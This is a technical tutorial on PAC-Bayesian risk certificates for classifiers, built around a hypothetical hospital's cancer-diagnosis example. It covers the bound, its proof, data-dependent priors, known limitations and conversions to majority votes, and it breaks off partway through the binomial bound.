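# PAC-Bayesian risk certificates for deployed classifiers, and what happens when data or systems change

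## What a risk certificate says

A PAC-Bayesian risk certificate is an upper limit on how often a classifier will err on new data. The true error rate cannot be computed, because nobody knows the full distribution of cases that a product will meet. The issuer instead computes the limit from a finite set of labelled examples, and it holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term in learning theory for guarantees that fail only with a small probability, chosen in advance. "Bayesian" refers to two probability distributions over classifiers, a prior and a posterior, which the calculation compares. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) lists diagnostic tools, credit-risk models and self-driving vehicles among the regulated products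 that need certified performance.

The usual way to estimate a classifier's error rate is to hold out some labelled examples and test the finished classifier on them. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) distinguishes bounds based on such a test from bounds that use the same examples to choose the classifier and to evaluate it. PAC-Bayesian bounds can be of the second kind. The issuer then doesn't have to hold out any labelled examples, but the bound has to include a penalty for using the same data twice.

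### Examples, errors and risk

The numbers in this section are for a hypothetical hospital that wants software to classify cell samples from breast lumps as malignant or benign. An example is an input paired with its correct label. Here, the input is the measurements of one patient's cell sample, and the label is the diagnosis that surgeons later confirmed. A classifier is any function that takes an input and returns a label.

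A loss function scores each prediction. The usual one for classification, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same score, so a hospital that considers one worse than the other needs a different loss or a separate certificate for each type of error.

The risk of a classifier $h$ is the probability that it errs on a new example from a distribution $D$, which for the hospital means the unknown frequencies with which patients of every kind arrive. The empirical risk is the error rate on a sample $S$ of $n$ examples:

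$$R(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y],\qquad \hat R_S(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

Anyone with the sample can compute a classifier's error rate on it, but not the classifier's true error rate. Langford gives the example of a weather rule that always predicts "no rain". It is wrong on 38 of 100 recorded days, while its true error rate might be 50%.

The theory requires the sample to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every example comes from the same distribution and none affects another. Repeated tosses of one coin are i.i.d. The hospital has 10,000 examples, one from each of 10,000 patients. If it had taken twenty cell samples from each of 500 patients, it would have the same number of records, but the sample would be far from i.i.d.

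### Voters, prior and posterior

Before looking at these 10,000 examples, the hospital builds thirty simple decision rules from older records. These rules are its voters, the base classifiers whose predictions it will combine. It also chooses a prior $\pi$, a probability distribution over the voters, without using these examples. It has no reason to favour any voter, so it gives each a probability of 1/30.

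The hospital then scores the voters. Voter A errs on 700 of the examples (7%), B on 1,000 (10%) and C on 1,400 (14%). The hospital keeps C because C tends to err on different patients from A and B. It gives A a weight of 0.4, B and C 0.3 each, and the other 27 voters zero. These weights are the posterior $\rho$, a distribution over the voters chosen after seeing the examples. The hospital may choose any weights it likes, whereas a posterior in Bayesian statistics follows from the prior by Bayes' rule.

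It can put the weights to use in two ways. The weighted majority vote is a fixed classifier that predicts the label with the largest total voter weight; with these weights, any two voters overrule the third. The randomised classifier draws one voter afresh for each prediction, A with probability 0.4 and B or C with 0.3 each, and returns that voter's answer. The literature calls it the Gibbs classifier. Its risk is the weighted average of the voters' risks, which we can write $R(\rho)$, and its empirical risk is

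$$\hat R_S(\rho)=0.4\times 7\%+0.3\times 10\%+0.3\times 14\%=10\%.$$

What remains is to measure how far the hospital moved from its prior once it had seen the data. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a finite list of voters is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_h \rho(h)\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the posterior equals the prior and positive otherwise. For the hospital it is $0.4\ln 12+0.6\ln 9\approx 2.31$. Putting all the weight on voter A would have given a larger divergence, $\ln 30\approx 3.40$. The divergence is infinite if the posterior puts weight on anything that has zero weight under the prior.

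That last property is why the theory uses distributions. A smooth prior over a neural network's continuum of possible settings gives each single setting probability zero, so a posterior concentrated on one setting has infinite KL divergence from the prior. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) avoids this by keeping a spread of controllers around the deployed one.

### The guarantee

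Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give the form that a typical PAC-Bayesian bound takes. For any prior $\pi$ fixed in advance,

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}\Big[\text{for all }\rho:\; R(\rho)\le f\big(\hat R_S(\rho),\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi),\,n,\,\delta\big)\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, and for every posterior at once, the risk of the randomised classifier is at most some function $f$ of its empirical risk, the KL divergence, the sample size and $\delta$. This limit rises with the empirical risk and the divergence, and falls as the sample grows. For the hospital's classifier, with an empirical risk of 10%, a divergence of 2.31 and a sample of 10,000, a standard version of $f$ with $\delta=0.05$ gives a limit of about 11.4%.

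Because "for all $\rho$" is inside the brackets, the guarantee covers every weighting at once. The hospital may therefore look at the scores, try a thousand weightings and keep the one with the lowest limit, and the guarantee still holds. The prior is outside the brackets, so the guarantee covers only one prior at a time. A hospital that tried ten priors and reported the best result would have to compute the limit for each one with $\delta/10$ in place of $\delta$.

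The idea goes back to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved the first bounds called PAC-Bayesian. The simplest of these covers a list of rules and gives each rule a penalty equal to the logarithm of one over its prior probability, which would be 3.40 if the hospital used voter A alone. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, states a version for distributions over any class of rules, including continuous ones, with the KL divergence as the penalty. This version can give a better limit for a posterior spread over many rules with similar error rates than for any single rule.

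McAllester wanted to keep the useful part of Bayesian reasoning, a prior that carries knowledge of the field, without having to assume that the prior is true. Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata (2018) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* that a PAC-Bayesian bound holds even if the prior is incorrect, whereas Bayesian inference must assume a correct one. If the hospital had put most of its prior on bad voters, the divergence would have been larger and the limit weaker, but still valid.

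### How to read the two numbers

A certificate contains two numbers that are easy to confuse. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example in which the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. The 0.12 bounds the risk on future predictions, while the 0.99 refers to the random draw of the sample from which the issuer computed that bound.

The confidence parameter $\delta$ is the largest allowed probability of drawing a sample for which the bound is false. Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata call it the "probability of being misled by the training set". If a hundred hospitals each had their own 10,000 patients and their own certificate at $\delta=0.05$, on average at most five of the certificates would be false, and no hospital could tell from its own figures whether its certificate was one of them. The 0.05 is not the chance that the next diagnosis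 is wrong, or the share of patients to whom the bound does not apply. The theorem also does not restrict how far the true risk may exceed the bound when the bound is false.

A higher confidence level raises the limit only slightly, because $\delta$ enters these bounds only through its logarithm. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the hospital's limit from 11.4% to about 11.6%.

Other statistical guarantees combine luck in the training data with luck in the new case. Conformal prediction, for example, outputs a range or set of answers meant to contain the true one, and its coverage guarantee is an average over both. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this guarantee still allows for an unusual batch of training data after which nearly all future ranges miss the true answer. A PAC-Bayesian certificate states the chance of a bad batch as a separate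 number.

The certificate gives no number for how unevenly errors are spread across patients, because the risk is an average over all patients drawn from $D$. A classifier that is wrong about every patient in a group making up a tenth of the total, and about 1.5% of the rest, has a risk of 11.35%, which is within the hospital's limit of 11.4%. An overall limit guarantees only that a group's error rate is at most the limit divided by the group's share of patients. This is 22.8% for a group that makes up half of all patients, but 114% for a group that makes up a tenth, which is no restriction.

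*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for prediction ranges. A doctor's forecasts can be right for 95% of all patients and for none under the age of 25, provided the older patients make up the difference. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can give useful exact guarantees for each individual. A method can guarantee 95% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients by demanding 99.5% overall, since the 0.5% error divided by the group's share is at most 5%. The paper proves that no method does essentially better than this. Its theorems concern ranges for a numerical outcome and do not carry over directly to error rates, but an overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group in the same way.

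Certifying a group's risk is easier if the auditor names the group in advance. The hospital can then compute a certificate from that group's examples alone, though the limit will be looser because $n$ is smaller. Checking whether two groups fare equally well requires more than an upper limit for each. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) bounds the difference between two groups' risks, which for a fixed classifier requires a lower limit on risk as well as an upper one.

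Even a low error rate can produce many errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, a service that makes 10 million decisions makes about 10,000 errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the errors affect people, which a bound on the error rate does not measure.

### The patient who needs one answer

The 11.4% applies to the randomised classifier, which the hospital is unlikely to use. Suppose voter A labels a patient's sample malignant while B and C label it benign. The randomised classifier then returns "malignant" with probability 0.4 and "benign" with probability 0.6. If it is run twice on the same sample, the two results differ 48% of the time.

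Leblanc and Germain use breast cancer diagnosis as their example of a setting where randomized predictions are unacceptable, because a patient must receive one consistent diagnosis, and answers that vary at random would erode trust and breach medical protocol. They add that randomness can obscure how a system reaches its predictions, which matters when someone must check them for fairness. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, also require a diagnosis to be reproducible. The same problem arises in control engineering, where engineers usually install one fixed controller.

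The weighted majority vote gives this patient the same answer, "benign", every time, but its risk is a different quantity from the one in the certificate. The randomised classifier errs 60% of the time on patients for whom B and C are both wrong, where the vote always errs, and 40% of the time on patients for whom only A is wrong, where the vote never does. McAllester expected votes to do better than random draws overall, but in 2003 he still described proving a better guarantee for them as an open problem. Going from a bound on the randomised classifier to a bound on one fixed classifier is called conversion, or derandomisation, and it usually weakens the guarantee, with the crudest method doubling the limit.

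### What an auditor has to check

The probability in the guarantee comes from a mathematical model of how the hospital got its data and how it will use its software. An auditor has to check whether the hospital's conduct fits that model on six points.

- The examples are independent. Langford calls independent draws from $D$ the "only unverifiable assumption" in his account, and concedes that even his weather example meets it only roughly, for days that are well apart.
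- They share one distribution. If the laboratory changed its staining method halfway through the 10,000 patients, the sample mixes two.
- The patients in use come from that same distribution. A second clinic with younger patients has a different one.
- The prior is untouched by the data. Neither the thirty voters nor their prior weights may depend on the 10,000 examples. Older or outside data may shape both, and dated records can show which data the hospital used.
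- The classifier is unchanged. New weights on the same thirty voters call only for a fresh calculation, since the guarantee covers every posterior. A retrained voter is a new object that the old prior did not include.
- The classifier does not influence its own data. If surgeons operate only on patients whom the software calls malignant, nobody confirms the benign verdicts, and the labelled examples that reach the hospital afterwards are partly the software's own selection.

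The effect of violating these conditions depends on which one fails. If the examples are dependent, or the prior was chosen using them, the limit can be false even for the population the hospital sampled. If the distribution changed while the hospital was collecting data, there is no single population for the limit to describe. A later change in the patients or the software doesn't affect whether the original statement is true, but the statement then describes patients the hospital no longer sees or a program it no longer runs.

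## Computing the bound for a randomised classifier

The limit of 11.4% in the hospital's certificate comes from the Seeger–Maurer bound. Matthias Seeger proved a first version in 2002, and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, tightened it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, still count it among the tightest bounds of its kind. They call it the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, as does the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). For any prior $\pi$ chosen without the sample, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ i.i.d. examples, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

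$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(\rho)\,\big\|\,R(\rho)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The lower-case kl on the left is the binary KL divergence, which compares two error rates instead of two distributions over voters:

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)=(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}+p\ln\frac pq.$$

It is zero when $p=q$ and grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. The inequality therefore limits how far the true risk can be from the empirical risk, and the certificate is the largest true risk the inequality allows.

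### The calculation for 100 voters

From here on, suppose the hospital built 100 voters from its older records instead of 30. It lists them with a prior weight of 1/100 each and dates the list before anyone opens the file of 10,000 patients.

It then scores the voters on the 10,000 patients. Voter A errs on 950 of them (9.5%), B on 1,000 (10%) and C on 1,080 (10.8%). The hospital gives them posterior weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the other 97 voters zero. The empirical risk of the randomised classifier is

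$$0.40\times 9.5\%+0.35\times 10\%+0.25\times 10.8\%=10\%,$$

and the KL divergence from the uniform prior is

$$0.40\ln 40+0.35\ln 35+0.25\ln 25\approx 3.52.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ the logarithmic term is $\ln(200/0.05)\approx 8.29$, so the right-hand side of the bound is $(3.52+8.29)/10{,}000\approx 0.00118$.

The last step is to invert the binary KL, which means finding the largest $q$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|q)$ is at most 0.00118. No simple formula gives this value, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The divergence is 0.00052 at $q=11\%$, 0.00115 at 11.5%, 0.00130 at 11.6% and 0.00199 at 12%, so the largest allowed $q$ lies between 11.5% and 11.6%. It is 11.52%, so the hospital can certify that its randomised classifier has a risk of at most about 11.5%.

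A cruder method uses Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)\ge 2(p-q)^2$, instead of the inversion. The gap between the two risks is then at most $\sqrt{0.00118/2}\approx 2.4$ percentage points, so the limit is 12.4%. The two methods differ more for very accurate classifiers. If the randomised classifier had made no errors on the sample, Pinsker's inequality would still give a limit of 2.4%, whereas the inversion would give 0.12%.

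The sample size matters most. With the same weights and error rate, 1,000 patients would give a limit of 14.9% and 100,000 would give 10.5%. The number of voters matters much less, because the limit depends on it only through its logarithm. Starting from 10,000 voters instead of 100 would increase the KL divergence by $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ and give a limit of 11.8%.

### Choosing the posterior

Many methods choose the posterior by minimising the bound itself. Bastian and colleagues trace these "self-bounding" algorithms to Freund in 1998. Wu and colleagues trained with an older, looser bound and a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, because both are easier to optimise. They then evaluated the resulting posterior with the kl bound and the real error counts. This is valid because the guarantee covers every posterior, however the issuer found it.

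If the hospital minimised this bound, it would drop two of its three voters. With all the weight on A, the empirical risk is 9.5%, the KL divergence is $\ln 100\approx 4.61$ and the limit is 11.1%, lower than for the mixture. Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound*, show the same effect on a toy problem, where minimising the bound on the randomised classifier concentrates the weight on a few voters. The average of individual error rates is the same whether the voters err on the same patients or on different ones. The hospital keeps B and C because this difference does affect the majority vote.

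With 100 voters, the hospital can compute the empirical risk exactly. A posterior over the settings of a neural network covers infinitely many classifiers, so the issuer has to estimate its empirical risk by drawing some of them. Wu and colleagues draw one classifier for each example in the evaluation set and add a second bound, with its own share of $\delta$, to cover the error of this estimate. An auditor should look for that second bound, because if the issuer treats the estimate as the exact empirical risk, the certificate doesn't account for the error from drawing classifiers at random.

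### Why the bound holds

The proof has three steps, and each assumption enters at a definite place. Some voters will look better on the sample than they are. The following quantity measures how misleading the sample is, averaged over the voters with their prior weights:

$$X(S)=\sum_h \pi(h)\,e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\|R(h))}.$$

Nobody can compute $X(S)$, since it contains the true risks, but the proof shows that it is rarely large.

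**Change of measure.** For any function $\varphi$ of the voters and any posterior $\rho$,

$$\sum_h\rho(h)\varphi(h)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\sum_h\rho(h)\ln\frac{\pi(h)e^{\varphi(h)}}{\rho(h)}\le\ln\sum_h\pi(h)e^{\varphi(h)}.$$

The equality only rearranges the definition of the KL divergence. The inequality is Jensen's: an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. Now take $\varphi(h)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\|R(h))$. The binary KL is convex, so the divergence between the two averaged risks is at most the average of the voters' divergences. Together these give

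$$n\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(\rho)\|R(\rho)\big)\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln X(S).$$

This step involves no probability over samples. It holds for each sample and for all posteriors at once, so the hospital may choose its weights after looking at the scores. The posterior appears only in the KL term, and $X(S)$ does not depend on the weights.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, $X(S)$ is at most its mean over samples divided by $\delta$. This is the only step of the proof that uses the confidence parameter, and Maurer calls it the loosest.

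**The mean of $X(S)$.** The mean over samples of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, provided the weights are constants:

$$\mathbb E_S\Big[\sum_h\pi(h)\,e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\|R(h))}\Big]=\sum_h\pi(h)\,\mathbb E_S\Big[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\|R(h))}\Big].$$

This swap is valid only if neither the prior nor the voters depend on the sample. If $\pi(h)$ changed with $S$, the analyst could not take it outside the expectation.

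What remains is the mean for a single fixed voter with true risk $r$. If the examples are i.i.d., the voter's errors are like tosses of one biased coin, and the number of errors $k$ has a binomial distribution. The mean is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk r^k(1-r)^{n-k}\Big(\frac{k/n}{r}\Big)^k\Big(\frac{1-k/n}{1-r}\Big)^{n-k}=\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk\Big(\frac kn\Big)^k\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)^{n-k}.$$

The unknown risk $r$ cancels, as *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) also shows, so the result depends only on $n$ and is the same for a good voter and a bad one. Maurer uses Stirling's formula for factorials to prove that the result is at most $2\sqrt n$ for $n\ge 8$. For the hospital, this limit is 200, and substituting it gives the bound. If the examples were dependent, the error count would no longer be binomial and the factor $2\sqrt n$ would not be justified.

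Maurer's argument also covers losses that take any value between 0 and 1, because the mean for such a loss is never larger than for a 0-1 loss with the same average. The hospital could therefore score a missed cancer as 1 and a false alarm as 0.2 and use the same formula, but the certificate would then bound the average loss instead of the error rate.

The three steps also work for other measures of distance between the two error rates, and *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) proves a general theorem for any convex measure.

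The numerator for the hospital totals 11.82. The KL divergence contributes 3.52, the confidence term $\ln(1/\delta)$ about 3.00, and $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ the largest share, 5.30. Before Maurer, this last term was $\ln(2n)$, which would have made the hospital's limit 11.8%. Without any such term, the limit would be 11.1%. Maurer didn't know whether the term could be eliminated, but he showed that the mean in the last step is at least $\sqrt n$ for 0-1 losses, so a proof that removed the term would need a different argument. Other bounds shrink or remove it, but they multiply the KL divergence by a constant above one. Maurer points out that these bounds are weaker than his whenever the divergence grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size, which he considers the usual case.

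### A prior that has seen the certified data

If an analyst scores the 100 voters and then sets the prior equal to the posterior, the KL divergence falls to zero and the formula gives 11.3% instead of 11.5%. The lower figure may be true, but it is no longer justified by the theorem. An auditor can't detect the problem from the figure and has to check the dated record of the prior.

In a more extreme case, the analyst builds a voter that stores the diagnoses of all 10,000 patients and predicts "benign" for everyone else. Its empirical risk is zero. If the analyst then puts the whole prior on this voter, the KL divergence is also zero, and the formula gives a limit below 0.1%. But if a third of new patients have malignant lumps, the voter's error rate on new patients is also a third. The proof fails where it swaps the expectations. The mean in the last step is at most 200 for a voter fixed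 in advance, but it is $1.5^{10{,}000}$ for the memorising voter.

The prior can depend on older records, and it could even depend on the distribution $D$ itself if somebody knew it. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) treats the prior as a parameter of the bound that the analyst is free to choose. The hospital's best guide to which voters should get a high prior weight is its own 10,000 patients, and there are several valid ways to use their data.

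### Letting data inform the prior

The simplest way to set the prior from data is to split the sample. The hospital uses some patients to set the prior and computes the bound on the rest. The prior is independent of the remaining patients, so the theorem applies, but $n$ now counts only those patients. Wu and colleagues credit the method to Ambroladze and co-workers in 2007, who noticed that it doesn't always help.

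Splitting the data gives the hospital little or no benefit. Suppose the prior learned from the first part has exactly the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so that the KL divergence is zero, and the empirical risk on the rest is still 10%. If the hospital uses 5,000 patients to learn the prior, its limit is 11.8%, worse than the 11.5% it had with a uniform prior and no split. If it uses 2,000, the limit is 11.4%. Even in this best case, splitting helps only if the hospital uses fewer than about 3,100 patients for the prior. With a uniform prior over 100 voters, the KL divergence adds so little to the limit that a better prior can't lower it much.

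Cross-bounding uses each half of the data both to set a prior and to certify a posterior. The hospital sets one prior on the first 5,000 patients and certifies a posterior on the second 5,000. It then swaps the halves and repeats the calculation to get a second prior, posterior and bound. Each bound uses $\delta/2$, so both hold together with 95% confidence. The final randomised classifier draws from either posterior with equal probability, and its risk is at most the average of the two bounds.

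Every patient now contributes to the certificate, but each of the two bounds still has 5,000 in its denominator. With KL divergences of zero and an empirical risk of 10% in both halves, the average of the two bounds is 11.9%. Cross-bounding is more useful when the hospital has no older records and must train the voters on these patients. It can train 50 voters on each half and score them on the other, whereas a single split would leave the second half out of the training. Averaging the two posteriors gives weights over all 100 voters, which the hospital can also use for a majority vote.

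Dziugaite and Roy proposed a method in 2018 that needs no split. They let the prior depend on the whole sample but require the algorithm that produces it to be differentially private, a property invented to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Such a prior can reflect broad patterns in the data but very little about any single patient, so it behaves almost like one chosen independently. Their bound has all $n$ examples in the denominator. In return it doubles the $2\sqrt n$ inside the logarithm and adds

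$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to the right-hand side. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the hospital would pay the equivalent of about 2.7 in the numerator for a chance to save at most 3.52. It would also have to prove that its algorithm is private and accept the random noise that privacy demands, which makes the prior less accurate. The method has more to offer where the divergence is large. In one of the network experiments by Wu and colleagues, a single step of training moved the distribution by a KL divergence of about 1,800.

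Wu and colleagues object to sample splitting because it throws away what the first part revealed about the reliability of the prior. A prior based on ten patients and one based on 5,000 get the same treatment. Their own method, Recursive PAC-Bayes, recovers this information by writing the risk of the posterior as a sum:

$$R(\rho)=\big[R(\rho)-\gamma R(\pi)\big]+\gamma R(\pi),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number such as 1/2, fixed without the data in the second part. The last term contains the risk of the prior, used as a randomised classifier. The prior came from the first part of the data, so it is itself a posterior relative to some still earlier, uninformed prior $\pi_0$. The Seeger–Maurer bound therefore covers it, and a posterior may depend on any part of the sample, so the calculation can use all $n$ examples.

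The bracketed term is the excess loss, the amount by which the posterior's risk exceeds the scaled-down risk of the prior. The second part of the data bounds this term, with the KL divergence from $\pi$ as the penalty. Because $\rho$ and $\pi$ make many of their errors on the same examples, these errors partly cancel, so the difference can vary less from sample to sample than the risk itself and allow a tighter bound. The excess loss can take four values rather than just 0 and 1, so Wu and colleagues split it into 0-1 pieces and apply the kl bound to each. They can also divide the data into more parts and repeat the step, using each posterior as the next prior.

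They tested the method on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), each with 60,000 training examples. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Digits: test error | Digits: bound | Clothing: test error | Clothing: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior, all data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
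| Prior from half the data, with excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, two parts | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, eight parts | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

The recursion needs several rounds to improve on the older excess-loss method, which computes a reference classifier on the first half of the data and bounds the posterior's excess loss over it. The recursion's bounds are looser with two parts and clearly tighter with eight. All these networks are weak classifiers by the standards of the two data sets, so the experiment is better evidence for how the methods rank than for the certificate a good network could get.

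The recursion has moderate drawbacks. Each of the $T$ rounds is allowed a failure probability of only $\delta/T$, the issuer has to compute and document a chain of $T$ bounds, and an error in an early bound carries through to the last. Wu and colleagues report that for neural networks the training takes about as long as processing all the data at once. They leave open how the method performs when data arrive over time and the issuer cannot choose how to split them, as with a system that its owner keeps updating.

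### Problems where the bound must fail

For some learning problems, no choice of prior makes the bound useful. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, study one of the easiest, in which every input is a whole number and the correct label is −1 up to some unknown cut-off and +1 above it. A learner that picks any cut-off consistent with its examples needs fewer than 50 of them to reach an error rate below 25% with 99% confidence, however large the range of possible inputs.

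Livni and Moran prove that PAC-Bayesian bounds can't explain this success. For any learning algorithm, fixed sample size and number $N$, there is a distribution with a perfect cut-off for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence exceeds $N$ or the posterior errs more than a quarter of the time. This holds for every prior, including priors chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

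A successful posterior has to switch from −1 to +1 somewhere near the cut-off. Moving the decisive example along the number line moves the switch too, which produces a long series of posteriors that each switch at a different place. A single prior can't be close to all of them, and the divergence grows with the number of places.

No single distribution of inputs makes the bound fail for every algorithm, because an analyst who knew the distribution could choose a short list of cut-offs in advance, spread the prior evenly over it, and get a good bound. In their proof, Livni and Moran therefore construct a separate distribution for each algorithm, using Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies the regular patterns found in any sufficiently large structure.

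According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers raised two objections. The first was that the paper used a PAC-Bayesian bound that is far from the tightest. Livni and Moran answered that Seeger's bound can fail too, and their theorem supports this because it concerns the KL divergence, which appears in both bounds. The second objection was that classification along a single line has little practical interest. They replied that the result extends to any class that contains these one-dimensional classifiers, such as linear classifiers in many dimensions. The reviewers mostly stayed favourable, though the response didn't answer some of their concerns.

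Livni and Moran note a more important caveat themselves, which is that the theorem matters only when the range of inputs is extraordinarily large. It forces the sample size to grow only with the iterated logarithm of the range, which is the number of times one must take a logarithm before the result falls to 1 or below. For a range of $2^{64}$, the number of different values a 64-bit computer word can hold, the iterated logarithm is 5.

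A uniform prior over $2^{64}$ cut-offs gives a KL divergence of 44.4 for any single cut-off. With 10,000 examples, no training errors and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the error rate is about 0.5%, which is a good certificate. With 50 examples, the bound is 63%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The learner already does well with 50 examples, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a classifier is bad.

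Two later papers describe failures closer to ordinary practice. Frey and colleagues consider a learner that estimates an average by taking the mean of its sample. It returns one exact number from a continuous range, so the KL divergence is infinite whatever the prior. They get a finite bound by dividing the sample into blocks and measuring the divergence for each block, but this bounds only the error averaged over all possible samples. They also prove that a bound that holds with a stated confidence can't in general be as tight, so the method doesn't yield a certificate.

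The usual remedy for an exact output is to add random noise to it and certify the noisy version. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) constructs convex problems on which this remedy fails for gradient descent, the standard method of training by small successive corrections, but notes that adding noise has given non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. None of these constructions affects the hospital's calculation, because with a uniform prior over 100 voters the KL divergence cannot exceed $\ln 100\approx 4.61$, whatever weights the hospital chooses.

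## Converting to a fixed vote by how often voters err together

The hospital's limit of 11.5% applies to the randomised classifier, but the program it wants to install is the weighted majority vote of A, B and C. The usual conversions start from the share of the voting weight that is wrong about a given patient:

$$W(x,y)=\sum_h\rho(h)\,\mathbf 1[h(x)\neq y].$$

$W$ is $0.40$ if only A errs on a patient and $0.60$ if B and C both err. The average of $W$ over all patients, $\mathbb E[W]$, is the risk of the randomised classifier. The vote can err only when $W\ge 1/2$, because otherwise the correct label has more than half the weight and wins. The vote's risk is therefore at most $\Pr[W\ge 1/2]$, and each conversion bounds this probability by an average that is easier to estimate.

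### Four bounds

**The factor-two bound.** Consider the step function that equals 1 when $W\ge 1/2$ and 0 otherwise. It never exceeds $2W$, so averaging over patients gives

$$R(\mathrm{MV})\le 2\,\mathbb E[W],$$

where MV stands for the majority vote. This is Markov's inequality. It is so old that Langford and Shawe-Taylor called it "the folk theorem" in 2002, as Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021) recount in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*. Nobody can improve the factor of two from the average alone. Suppose slightly more than half of the weight errs on 20% of patients and every voter is right about the rest. The average risk is then just over 10%, and the vote errs on 20%.

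**The second-order bound.** The curve $4W^2$ also lies on or above the step function, and below $2W$ wherever $W$ is under one half. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, use it to get

$$R(\mathrm{MV})\le 4\,\mathbb E[W^2],\qquad \mathbb E[W^2]=\sum_{h,h'}\rho(h)\rho(h')\Pr[h\text{ and }h'\text{ both err}].$$

The second formula comes from multiplying out the square. It shows that $\mathbb E[W^2]$ is the joint error, the probability that two voters drawn independently from the posterior both err on the same patient.

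**The C-bound.** A shifted parabola can fit the step function better. For any number $\mu$ below 1/2, the ratio $(W-\mu)^2/(1/2-\mu)^2$ is never negative and is at least 1 when $W\ge 1/2$. Hence

$$R(\mathrm{MV})\le\frac{\mathbb E[(W-\mu)^2]}{(1/2-\mu)^2}.$$

Setting $\mu=0$ gives the second-order bound. If $\mathbb E[W]$ is below 1/2, the best choice is $\mu=\mathbb E[W]-\mathrm{Var}(W)/(1/2-\mathbb E[W])$, and substituting it gives

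$$R(\mathrm{MV})\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)+(1/2-\mathbb E[W])^2}.$$

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote* (Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues, 2006) derives this formula directly from the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which bounds how often a quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) analyses it at length. Wu and colleagues published the derivation through $\mu$ three years before the paper on Recursive PAC-Bayes. The variance of $W$ equals the average covariance between the errors of two voters, so it is small when different voters err on different patients.

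**The binomial bound.** Imagine drawing $N$ voters from the posterior for each patient and checking whether at least half of them err. When $W\ge 1/2$, this happens with probability at least 1/2. The vote's risk is therefore at most twice the average of that probability:

$$R(\mathrm{MV})\le 2\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nj W^j(1-W)^{N-j}\Big].$$

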